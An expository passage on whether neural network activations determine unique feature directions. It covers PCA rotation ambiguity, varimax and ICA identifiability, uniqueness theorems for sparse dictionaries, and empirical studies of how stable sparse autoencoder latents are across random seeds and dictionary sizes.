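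When two variances are equal, even a fixed dataset and metric don't determine the principal components. If the covariance is the identity, every direction has variance 1, so any orthonormal basis can serve as the components. Nearly equal variances make the components unstable for the same reason. With covariance diag(1.01, 1), the leading component lies along the first axis, but adding a covariance of 0.01 between the coordinates turns it by about 32°.

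The sparse coordinates from the beginning of this section have exactly the same variance in every direction. Their axes are easy to see in a plot, but principal component analysis can't identify them, so any method that does must use more than the variances and covariances.

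## How sparse or non-Gaussian data can fix directions

Psychologists faced the problem of choosing between rotated axes in the 1930s, when Louis Leon Thurstone developed multiple factor analysis, which explains many measurements by a few hidden factors.

### Rotations in factor analysis

Suppose students take an exam with 50 questions, and two abilities explain most of the differences in their answers. Factor analysis gives each student a pair of scores z and each question a pair of weights. If the weights are the rows of a matrix W, the predicted answers are Wz. As with a network's layers, (WRᵀ)(Rz) = Wz for any rotation R, so rotated factors fit the answers equally well. After a rotation, a factor that looked like verbal ability becomes a mixture of verbal and mathematical ability.

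In 1956, Anderson and Rubin showed that Gaussian factors make this problem unavoidable. If the two scores are independent Gaussians with equal variance, the cloud of scores is round, so rotating the scores doesn't change their distribution. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, note that the textbooks repeating this result also report that rotating the factors often makes them easier to interpret.

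Thurstone wanted to choose the rotation that gives the factor matrix the most zeros, a pattern he called simple structure. He wrote that the idea met "a storm of protest from the statisticians". To check a solution, he plotted pairs of factors against each other and looked for "radial streaks". In a convincing plot, most points lie near the origin or along two lines through it. He warned that no placement of the axes would be convincing if the points filled a circle evenly.

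Henry Kaiser's varimax method (1958) replaced this judgment by eye with a formula. It chooses the rotation that maximizes the variance of the squared entries in each column, summed over the columns. For principal components scaled to equal variance, this is the same as maximizing the sum of the fourth powers of all the entries. The point (3, 4) contributes 3⁴ + 4⁴ = 337 to that sum, but if the axes are rotated so that the same point becomes (5, 0), it contributes 5⁴ = 625. Varimax therefore tends to choose axes on which many entries are close to zero and a few are large.

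Rohe and Zeng argue that varimax can estimate real factors. They start from James Clerk Maxwell's 1860 theorem that independent variables must be Gaussian if their joint distribution is the same after every rotation. So if the factors are independent and not Gaussian, some rotations change the distribution of the scores, even though no rotation changes the fit. The argument requires independence. Points spread evenly over a disc are not Gaussian, but the disc has no special axes. Its two coordinates are dependent, because when one is large the other must be small.

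Varimax needs a slightly stronger condition, that each factor has a kurtosis above 3. Rohe and Zeng prove that if the factors are also independent, varimax recovers them up to their order and signs, given unlimited data. They also prove that if a variable has a finite fourth moment and is zero more than five-sixths of the time, but not always, its kurtosis is above 3. So when Thurstone looked for zeros, he was checking a condition under which the data determine the rotation, although he didn't describe it that way.

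They tried the method on 300,000 *New York Times* articles, recording which of 102,660 words appeared in each. Plots of the leading principal components showed streaks at various angles, and varimax lined the streaks up with the axes. *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax* (2023) also assumes heavy tails, in a version of the method that finds one factor at a time. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) examines when varimax fails as the tails become lighter or the number of factors grows.

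### Kurtosis along one direction

Projection kurtosis helps explain why heavy tails reveal the axes. For a fixed direction, it is the average fourth power of the activation vectors' components along that direction, after subtracting their mean, divided by the square of their variance.

Suppose two independent sources, s₁ and s₂, have mean 0, variance 1 and excess kurtosis 3 (a kurtosis of 6). Along a direction at angle t to the first source's axis, the value is s₁ cos t + s₂ sin t. Its variance is cos²t + sin²t = 1 at every angle, which is why principal components can't find the sources. The average fourth power of each source is 6, so the average fourth power of the combination is

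6 cos⁴t + 6 cos²t sin²t + 6 sin⁴t

The terms with odd powers of a source disappear because the sources are independent and have mean 0. Since 3 = 3(cos²t + sin²t)², subtracting 3 leaves

excess kurtosis = 3(cos⁴t + sin⁴t)

This is 3 along either source, 1.875 at 30° and 1.5 at 45°. For Gaussian sources, it is 0 at every angle. A mixture of independent sources is closer to Gaussian than the sources themselves, so one can look for the sources along the directions where the data are least Gaussian.

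The same search finds the sparse coordinates that principal components did not recover. Each coordinate is zero on 90% of inputs and otherwise √10 or −√10, so its average fourth power is 0.1 × 100 = 10. Subtracting the Gaussian value of 3 gives an excess kurtosis of 7 along the axes, compared with 3.5 halfway between them.

Projection kurtosis can differ greatly from coordinate kurtosis, which compares the entries of a single activation vector. Suppose one coordinate is about 20 on every input, with small Gaussian variations, and the others are ordinary Gaussians. Coordinate kurtosis is high, but the projection kurtosis along that coordinate is 3, because subtracting the mean leaves only the Gaussian variations.

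A few unusual inputs can also produce a high projection kurtosis. In the earlier sample of 4,096 tokens from LLaMA2-13B, the massive activations on a single token would give a kurtosis of about 4,000 along their shared direction. Rohe and Zeng had a similar problem with the newspaper articles, and discarded 12 of the first 50 principal components because a few articles dominated them.

If both sources have light tails, the pattern reverses. A uniform distribution has an excess kurtosis of −1.2, so two independent uniform sources give −1.2 along their own axes and −0.6 at 45°. Varimax maximizes kurtosis, so it would wrongly choose the 45° axes. Minimizing kurtosis instead would recover the right ones from the same data.

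### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) treats the observed vector x as a mixture

x = As

where s is a list of independent sources and A is an unknown matrix. Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, showed when the distribution of x determines A. Suppose that A is invertible and no source is constant. Then the distribution determines A, up to the order and scale of its columns, exactly when at most one source is Gaussian. Order and scale remain free because one can always renumber the sources, or double a source and halve its column.

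Comon describes ICA as an extension of principal component analysis, which imposes independence only to the second order by removing correlations. In d dimensions, A has d² entries, but a covariance matrix has only d(d + 1)/2 independent ones. If each source has variance 1, the covariances leave d(d − 1)/2 unknowns, which is the number of angles needed to specify a rotation. Rescaling the data with the covariances until the variance is 1 in every direction therefore leaves only a rotation unknown.

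To determine the rotation, Comon relied on a theorem that Georges Darmois and Viktor Skitovich proved in the 1950s. By this theorem, if two weighted sums of the same independent variables are independent of each other, every variable with a nonzero weight in both sums must be Gaussian. For example, let s₁ and s₂ be fair coin flips worth 1 or −1. Their sum and difference are uncorrelated but not independent, because if the sum is 2, the difference must be 0. The sum and difference of two independent Gaussians with equal variance are independent.

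Suppose the same data had two descriptions, x = As and x = Br, both with independent sources. Then r = Cs, where C = B⁻¹A. If a source sᵢ contributed to two entries of r, those entries would be independent sums that share sᵢ, so sᵢ would have to be Gaussian. Each non-Gaussian source therefore contributes to only one entry of r. If one source is Gaussian and the rest are not, the Gaussian source can't contribute to two entries either, because it would make them correlated and no other Gaussian source could cancel the correlation. So C can only reorder and rescale the sources.

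The argument also applies when several sources are Gaussian. The data still determine the columns of A for the non-Gaussian sources, and only the Gaussian sources can mix with each other.

*A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation* gives a more direct proof, based on the second derivatives of the logarithm of the density. The idea is easiest to see after the data have been rescaled so that A is a rotation. Because the sources are independent, the log density is a sum of separate functions of s₁, s₂ and so on. At each point, its matrix of second derivatives is

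A D Aᵀ

where D is diagonal and its ith entry depends only on sᵢ. The columns of A are eigenvectors of this matrix, and the data determine them if the entries of D differ. For a Gaussian source with variance 1, the entry is −1 everywhere. Two such sources always have equal entries, so any rotated pair of axes would serve as their eigenvectors. For a non-Gaussian source with a smooth density, the entry varies from point to point.

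Unlike principal components, the directions that ICA finds do not depend on how we measure length. If we transform the data x = As by an invertible matrix M, then Mx = (MA)s, so the sources s stay the same and their directions transform with the data. If a network's activations came from independent non-Gaussian sources, those sources would therefore be statistically privileged even where the architecture does not determine an inner product.

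### More features than dimensions

Comon's theorem requires as many dimensions as sources, but a layer with superposition would have more features than dimensions. Extensions of ICA allow more sources than dimensions, but the mixing matrix A then has no inverse, so knowing A is no longer enough to work out the sources' strengths.

Kurtosis can also fail to identify the feature directions even when a plot of the data would show them clearly. Take the three features 120° apart, and suppose that one of them, chosen at random, is present at strength 1 on 10% of inputs and that none is present on the rest. The data points lie at the origin and at three places around it, but the projection kurtosis is 15 along every direction in the plane, because the fourth powers of the cosines always add up to 9/8.

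Theorems about sparse dictionaries instead assume that only a few features are present at once. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, consider data of the form y = Aa. The m columns of A are the dictionary's directions, and the code a lists their strengths, at most k of which are nonzero. They ask when any other description of the data with m directions and at most k active features must match the original, up to order and scale.

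A must satisfy the spark condition, which requires different k-sparse codes to produce different vectors. Equivalently, any 2k directions must be linearly independent, which requires at least 2k dimensions. The three directions in the plane satisfy the condition for k = 1 but not for k = 2, because w₁ + w₂ = −w₃, so the same vector has two codes.

The proof is short when k = 1. Every data point then lies on one of m lines through the origin. If another dictionary of m directions also describes each point with a single direction, it must have one direction along each line, so it has no others.

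For larger k, each combination of k features produces a flat subspace instead of a line. If k = 2, for example, the data might include many inputs with features 1 and 2, and many with features 1 and 3. Each group fills a plane. With enough points in each group, any other two-sparse dictionary for the data has to reproduce both planes. The planes meet in a line, which is the direction of feature 1. Hillar and Sommer extend this argument to every k. Unlike the most general earlier theorem, theirs doesn't require the other dictionary to satisfy the spark condition.

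The drawback is that the theorem requires many samples. Let T be the number of ways to choose k features from m. One version requires k + 1 random samples from each combination, or (k + 1)T in total. Another version, which works for every dictionary satisfying the spark condition, uses kT² suitably chosen samples. For ten features with two active at a time, T is 45, so the two versions use 135 and 4,050 samples. For 4,096 features with 40 active, the smaller number is about 10⁹⁸, which is more than any real dataset could contain. The theorem shows only that these numbers are sufficient, so fewer samples may be enough.

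Features can be recovered even when they outnumber the dimensions. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) estimates that with a million concepts, 100 of them active at once, a nonlinear method could recover the concepts' strengths from about 920 dimensions, while a linear method would need about 20,000. The 920 figure matches a standard scaling rule, k ln(m/k) = 100 × ln(10,000), where m is the number of concepts, k is the number active, and the rule's unknown constant is set to 1. It also assumes that the dictionary of concept directions is already known, and finding that dictionary is harder.

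### Theorems about sparse autoencoders

Hillar and Sommer compare dictionaries of the same size, but someone training a sparse autoencoder doesn't know how many features the network has. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, compare dictionaries of different sizes. They assume that the representation is a sparse combination of M directions, with nonnegative strengths and at most K active at once. They also assume that no small set of directions is close to linearly dependent, and that the inputs cover every combination of K features thoroughly.

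Under these assumptions, no other dictionary can describe every input exactly with fewer than K active features. A dictionary with fewer than M directions needs at least 2K active features for some inputs. For example, three features might lie at 0°, 45° and 90° in the plane, with one present at a time. A dictionary with only the 0° and 90° directions can describe all the data, but it needs both for the feature at 45°.

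When K is at least 2, no finite dataset satisfies the condition on the inputs, because finitely many points always lie on finitely many lines. A dictionary could then give each input its own direction and use one active feature at a time. The condition against near-dependence excludes some of these dictionaries but not all. The theorem therefore concerns all the inputs a model could receive, while an investigator has only a sample.

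In a second theorem, Peng and colleagues show that a dictionary that is too small and only approximately accurate still recovers the most common features, if its error is within a constant factor of the best possible and K is set correctly. The guarantee covers any feature whose frequency exceeds a constant multiple of the combined frequency of the features that don't fit in the dictionary. If the frequency of the ith most common feature is proportional to 1/i², the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows at least in proportion to the square root of the dictionary's size.

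Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, ask whether two training runs must produce nearly the same dictionary and feature strengths. They show that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable strengths. Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The vector (7, 7) equals 7 times the first direction plus 7 times the second, and also 5 times the third plus 5 times the fourth. Both combinations use two features and reconstruct the vector exactly, so limiting the number of active features does not rule out either one. A penalty on the sum of the strengths would favor the second combination, since its sum is 10 rather than 14.

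Their positive result is that the two autoencoders' dictionaries and codes match, up to order, sign and an error that shrinks to zero with the reconstruction error, under three conditions. Both autoencoders must have a low reconstruction error on almost every input. The directions active on any two inputs, taken together, must be nearly perpendicular, which is easier to check than the usual condition in compressed sensing, which covers every possible combination of features. The features must also occur in varied combinations and strengths. In the researchers' experiments on Pythia-160M, the mean squared error was still 0.15 to 0.18 for activation vectors of length 1, so the limit of zero error is only a rough guide to real autoencoders.

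After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues checked the proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. They found that their original assumption about varied strengths was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one. They argue only informally that violations of the new assumption are pathological.

Another uniqueness result applies in the limit where features are so rare that almost no input has more than one. According to *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the best autoencoder in that limit is unique and recovers the true features, as long as no two feature directions have a positive inner product. This restriction is severe, because a space of d dimensions has room for at most 2d such directions. A residual stream with 4,096 dimensions could hold at most 8,192, far fewer than superposition would allow.

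Even if a unique best dictionary exists, training may not find it. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) addresses this problem with a training method that adjusts each autoencoder neuron's bias to keep its firing rate near a target, instead of using a sparsity penalty.

### Dependent and dense features

Real features are often dependent. If two features always occur together, no method can separate them using the activations alone. A more common case is a hierarchy, in which every input with the feature "labrador" also has the feature "dog".

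Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that the usual penalty on the sum of the strengths works against recovering hierarchical features. Suppose "dog" has the direction (1, 0) and "labrador" has the direction (0, 1), so that a labrador produces (1, 1). Describing a labrador with these two directions takes strengths that sum to 2. If the dictionary replaces (0, 1) with (0.71, 0.71), it can describe a labrador with a single strength of 1.41, and the "dog" direction then responds only to other dogs. This lowers the penalty without reducing accuracy, but the dictionary no longer contains the two original features.

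Dorrell derives a condition that any optimal dictionary must meet. It rules out a feature that turns on only while another feature is on. A pair of features easily meets the condition if each one covers its full range of strengths while the other is off. Meeting the condition does not show that the features are optimal, let alone real.

Peng and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about hierarchies, partly because they limit the number of active features instead of penalizing their total strength. In their model, a large enough dictionary recovers which inputs activate the parent and child features, but not the features' exact directions. Suppose "dog" has direction (1, 0) and "labrador" has direction (0, 1). An input with "dog" at strength 2 and "labrador" at strength 1 is then (2, 1), which also equals 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (−1, 1). Since "dog" is active whenever "labrador" is, we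 can rewrite every labrador input this way and each feature will still be active on the same inputs, even though the direction for "labrador" has turned by 45°.

Dense features, which vary on almost every input, cause a different problem. Suppose a network represents a dense quantity, such as a word's position in the sentence, along one direction. An autoencoder whose strengths can't be negative may use one direction for values above the middle and the opposite direction for values below it. In a one-dimensional model with a very small penalty, Dorrell finds that the best dictionary uses two opposite directions if the quantity is above its minimum on more than half of inputs, and one direction otherwise. Someone who counted features by counting dictionary entries would then count a single dense quantity twice.

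ICA can recover dense sources if they are independent and at most one is Gaussian. The features an investigator can recover therefore depend partly on whether the method assumes independence or sparsity.

### Nonlinear mixing

All of these theorems assume that features combine linearly. If the mixing can be any smooth, invertible function, independence alone no longer determines the sources. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved this in 1999 by showing how to construct independent components from almost any data. For two observed variables, the first component can be the percentile of x₁, and the second can be the percentile of x₂ among inputs with the same value of x₁. These components are independent whatever process produced the data. Starting with x₂, or with a rotated version of the data, generally gives different independent components.

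Locatello and colleagues proved a similar result about learned representations in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019). They hide a rotation inside a nonlinear function. If two independent uniform sources are each stretched until they have the same Gaussian distribution, their joint distribution is round, so rotating it by 45° doesn't change it. Reversing the stretching then gives two new variables that are also independent and uniform, but each depends on both original sources. A model built from the new variables can produce exactly the same data as the original model.

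Later theorems avoid this problem by using extra information or restricting the mixing. One approach uses an additional observed variable, such as time or input type, that changes the distribution of the sources. Suppose in a second condition, the first source has variance 4 after the same stretching, while the second still has variance 1. Rotating them by 45° gives two variables with a covariance of 1.5 or −1.5, so they are no longer independent. With enough such conditions and some technical assumptions, the data determine the sources up to their order and a possibly nonlinear change of scale for each. Other theorems restrict the mixing function, for example by letting each source affect only some of the observed variables.

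The impossibility results don't rule out linear features in a network's activations, which only require the map from feature strengths to the activation vector to be linear. But theorems that assume a linear map don't apply if the network encodes some features along curves, or if an investigator wants to recover the causes behind the text.

### Uniqueness depends on the model

Two models can each give a unique set of directions for the same data, and the two sets can differ. Suppose activation vectors fall equally often at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). If we assume two independent sources, ICA gives the horizontal and vertical axes, each with a strength of 1 or −1. If we assume that only one feature is active at a time and that its strength can be negative, the directions must be the two diagonals. Both models describe the data exactly with two directions, but one pair is rotated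 45° from the other. More data of the same kind would not help us choose between them.

A uniqueness theorem therefore shows that the activations determine the directions if a certain model of the activations is true, and that model needs separate evidence. Peng and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't prove that atomic features exist. They note that one could take such a strong conclusion as evidence against the assumption behind it. Nelson and colleagues don't claim to recover the true features either. They treat agreement between training runs as a prerequisite, because if two runs give incompatible accounts of a network's mechanism, at least one must be wrong.

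The theorems also use only the distribution of activations, so they don't show whether later layers read the directions they identify. In the example with four points, if a later layer read along the horizontal axis, that would be some reason to prefer the independent sources. Peng and colleagues instead test their model's predictions. If the model is right, dictionaries trained on different data should share the features that are common in both datasets, and many features in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one.

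## Whether sparse dictionaries find the same directions

If a model's activations determine a unique sparse dictionary, two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on them should learn the same directions. Researchers have tested this by training SAEs that differ only in the random seed for their starting weights. Both dictionaries describe the same activations in the same coordinates, so they can be compared without the rotation that McCann used to map dictionaries between separately trained models.

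### Matching two dictionaries

Researchers call each entry in an SAE's dictionary a latent, to distinguish it from whatever features the network really has. Latents have no fixed order, so latent 17 in one dictionary may correspond to latent 4,052 in another. To pair them, researchers compute the cosine between every direction in one dictionary and every direction in the other. They can then match each latent with its nearest neighbour, or use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one matching with the highest total cosine.

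Suppose one dictionary has directions at 0° and 20°, and the other has directions at 10° and 90°. Both directions in the first dictionary have the 10° direction as their nearest neighbour, so the average cosine is 0.98. A one-to-one matching must also use the 90° direction, which lowers the best average to 0.66. In real dictionaries, nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching usually give similar results.

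Researchers also have to turn the matching into a score. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses the average of the best cosines, the share of latents whose best cosine is above 0.7, and a stricter share that also compares the encoders. A cosine of 0.7 (an angle of about 46°) is well above chance in 768 dimensions, where the best match for a direction among 32,768 random ones would have a cosine of only about 0.15.

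The average best cosine can be high even when many latents have no close match. If 75% of latents match perfectly and the rest have a best cosine of 0.2, the average is 0.8.

### Changing only the seed

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to a change of seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of the sixth MLP block of Pythia-160M, using 8 billion tokens. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched those of the same latent in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

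Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained from different random seeds shared only 42% of their latents. In a set of nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. In Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each, trained from different seeds, shared only 30%.

Some of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its automatic explanation scored 0.865 out of 1. Its matched latent in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and responded to characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. A single training run can therefore miss directions that people would find meaningful.

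Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that high consistency is attainable and that researchers should routinely report it. Their score is the average absolute cosine after one-to-one matching. TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 8 of Pythia-160M scored 0.82, while standard SAEs, which use ReLU and a penalty on the sum of the strengths, scored 0.47. TopK also scored highest on Gemma 2 2B, at 0.79.

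These scores conflict less with the 42% than they seem to. Song and colleagues used half as many latents and chose the settings that gave each design its highest consistency. Even so, about 17% of the matched pairs they analysed from two TopK runs had a cosine below 0.58. The average cosine also varied with how often a latent was active, from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most common.

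Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is only a pragmatic way to divide up activation space. Song and colleagues answer that even a pragmatic division is more useful if its parts are stable, because researchers can reuse interpretations across SAEs.

### Larger studies of stability

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active per token. For each latent, they measured how often a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 reappeared in the other runs. They called a latent stable if this happened in at least 95% of runs, and unstable if it happened in at most 5%. They also compared several designs:

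| SAE design | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

JumpReLU sets a value to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent. The ReLU SAEs were the most stable but reconstructed the activations less accurately for a given number of active latents.

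Paulo and Belrose also found that ReLU SAEs were more stable than TopK SAEs, the opposite of what Song and colleagues reported. Part of the disagreement may come from dead latents, which almost never activate and which lower average stability. Song and colleagues had many more of them in their standard SAEs than in their TopK SAEs. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues warn that differences in design and experimental settings make it hard to draw general conclusions.

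Unstable latents also mattered less to the model. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, versus 0.44% for stable ones, and more often responded to surface details such as punctuation or fragments of words. To compensate for the difference in frequency, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, but removing the unstable ones still did much less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions.

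In a smaller study, *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70m with 8,192 latents and three seeds. With 64 latents active per token, 64% of latents reappeared in both other runs, compared with 56% with 128 active and 3% with 256 active. Most latents in the last case were dead, but even among the live ones, only about 16% were stable.

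Lim and colleagues also compared the activations of matched latents. With 64 or 128 latents active, the median correlation between the activations of a stable latent and its match was 0.90, while the correlation with the second-best match was close to zero. So these latents agree in what activates them as well as in direction.

True agreement may be lower than these studies suggest. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues each trained their SAEs on the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues say this probably makes latents easier to match.

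### Splitting, absorption and canonical units

SAEs trained with different seeds can learn matching latents even when changing the dictionary size produces different ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They tested completeness and atomicity by comparing SAEs of different sizes.

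A larger dictionary often divides a broad latent into narrower ones, an effect called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing computer files as text. In a larger SAE it split into three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. One direction can describe only what these cases have in common, so using separate directions reduces the reconstruction error when the dictionary has enough latents.

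Feature absorption comes mainly from the pressure to keep few latents active, as in Dorrell's model, where the "dog" direction stopped responding to labradors. Paulo and Belrose describe an example from earlier research where one latent responds to words starting with L and another to "lion". If the "lion" latent also represents the initial L, the general latent stays off for "lion", and anyone using the general latent to detect words starting with L would miss "lion".

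Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main reason why dictionaries trained from different seeds find different directions, since longer training increases both absorption and how closely their directions match.

To test whether a smaller SAE's dictionary is complete, Leask and colleagues added latents from a larger SAE to it. They used eight SAEs trained on layer 8 of the smallest GPT-2, ranging in size from 768 to 98,304 latents. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest SAE, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding such latents usually improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, so it had left out information that the larger one captured.

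"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether the directions in a large dictionary can be broken down further by training a second sparse autoencoder on all 49,152 of them. The second autoencoder described each direction as a combination of about four of its own directions on average. The direction for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into directions for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

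Composite latents like this can arise because they reduce the number of latents active on each input. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can describe a blue square by activating the "blue" and "square" latents. A larger dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one active latent per input.

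The evidence against completeness is stronger than the evidence against atomicity. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the large dictionary's directions, so the Einstein latent may contain something specific to Einstein that its listed parts leave out. But the directions change with dictionary size while the network stays the same, so the choice among these dictionaries depends partly on the analyst. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

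### The shapes that SAEs assume

The design of an SAE also affects which concepts it can represent with a single latent. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) studies the region of activation space in which each latent is active. A latent can respond to exactly one concept only if this region matches the region the concept occupies.

Suppose two latents read the first and second coordinates of a vector in the plane. In a ReLU SAE with a bias of −1, each latent is active when its coordinate exceeds 1, so both are active at (2, 3) and neither is active at (0.5, 0.2). In a TopK SAE that keeps only the larger value and has no biases, only the second latent is active at (2, 3), and only the first is active at (0.5, 0.2).

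A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it suits concepts that such a boundary can separate from the rest. In a TopK SAE, the latents compete, and each is active in a set of wedges or pyramids that spread from the origin. This suits concepts that differ in angle. TopK also allows the same number of active latents on every input, so it fits best when all concepts have the same number of dimensions.

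Real concepts may not have the shapes that some SAE designs are suited to find. Hindupur and colleagues cite evidence that some networks represent the days of the week around a circle, which takes two dimensions, while the truth of a statement may take only one. They also cite features that depend on a vector's length as well as its direction. They designed an SAE called SpaDE to handle concepts with different numbers of dimensions and curved boundaries, and report that it finds concepts that those other designs miss.

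Their argument implies that agreement between seeds is not enough, because two SAEs of the same design are built on the same assumptions. Both could learn very similar latents that reflect those assumptions more than the network's structure.

### Interpretable latents in random networks

An interpretable latent need not reflect anything the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 latents per SAE, then used the explanation to judge whether the tokens highlighted in a text were the ones that activated the latent.

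In many settings, especially in the larger models, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones. The scores fell to near chance only when Heap and colleagues replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with fresh random noise, so that the same word had a different vector every time.

This suggests that much of the interpretable structure can come from the text. Even in a network with random weights, "teapot" has the same embedding wherever it occurs, so it can still be detectable in later layers. An SAE could then find a latent for "teapot" in an untrained network. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random networks only preserve the sparse structure of their input or also add to it.

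The latents did differ between the trained and random networks. In the random networks, they tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while in later layers of the trained networks they responded to a wider range, as one would expect if the model had learned more abstract features. A good explanation of a latent is therefore weak evidence of learned structure if it describes only a particular word.

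Stability distinguished trained models from random ones better than explanation scores did. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialized GPT-2, almost no latents were stable, although many explanations still scored well. The instability is puzzling if each token has a fixed direction that every run could find. Different runs may have grouped the tokens differently, because GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and the dictionary had only 16,384 latents.

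### Why dictionaries disagree

Two runs might find different directions because training failed to find the best dictionary, because the activations don't meet the SAE's assumptions, or because several dictionaries are equally good.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between SAEs to training. An SAE's loss function can have many separate minima, so different starting weights can lead to different ones. If that were the whole explanation, enough training by a good enough method should remove the disagreement. Longer training did reduce it in their experiments, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

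Gerasimov and colleagues also collected latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built new SAEs from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, these SAEs explained nearly as much variance as ordinary ones. So more reproducible dictionaries of almost equal quality exist, but ordinary training doesn't find them. If they are no better at reconstruction, the training objective does little to favour them. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise argues that an SAE's functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

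There is better evidence that violated assumptions matter. Song and colleagues created artificial data from 16 known directions in eight dimensions, with three active at a time. TopK SAEs of the right size recovered the directions with an average cosine of 0.97, so training can succeed when the theorem's conditions roughly hold. Standard SAEs reached only 0.63, little better than the roughly 0.6 that random directions would score in so few dimensions.

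Agreement fell when the dictionary was the wrong size. With 160 latents for 80 true features, the SAEs matched the true features with a score of 0.95 but matched each other with a score of only 0.77, because each run used its spare latents differently. With 80 latents for 800 true features, the scores were 0.75 and 0.60. A real SAE may have both problems, with too many latents for common concepts and too few for rare ones.

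The codes may also not be unique if too many latents are active. By the scaling rule k ln(m/k), again with its unknown constant set to 1, the SAEs that Lim and colleagues trained would need about 310 dimensions with 64 active latents, 530 with 128 and 890 with 256, while Pythia-70m's residual stream has 512. The rule is only a rough guide, but it is consistent with the collapse in stability at 256 active latents.

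Some activations might have no unique sparse description. Suppose a network represents the time of day as a point on a circle, with all times equally common. Four directions 90° apart can describe every point exactly, with at most two active. Turning all four by 10° gives a dictionary with the same error and the same average sparsity penalty. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) contrasts two ways of describing such concepts, by directions and by sample points along the curve. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, the paper argues that a concept with several dimensions can have several valid SAE bases.

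Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2, where the unstable latents differed between runs but covered similar subspaces. Those subspaces were large, which weakens the evidence. Their effective dimension was about 60% of the full space's dimension, and a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the variance of randomly oriented vectors.

Gerasimov and colleagues also showed that the mechanism can work in artificial data, where 20 of 100 known features lay in a single plane. Directions in that plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, while the other features almost always reappeared. The data still contained information about the 20 features, because each input had eight active features and about a third of inputs had exactly one from the plane. Grouping inputs with only one active unstable latent partly recovered these features. Disagreement within a shared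 subspace can therefore mean that the SAE failed to find features that were identifiable from the data.

Lim and colleagues found that latents with many close neighbours were more stable, although they had expected the reverse because a crowded region seems to leave more freedom to choose directions. Matched latents in the most crowded regions were also the most similar in which tokens activated them, so they were not arbitrary choices from a shared subspace. This counts against ambiguity as an explanation for the crowded latents, but it does not show what happens to the unstable ones.

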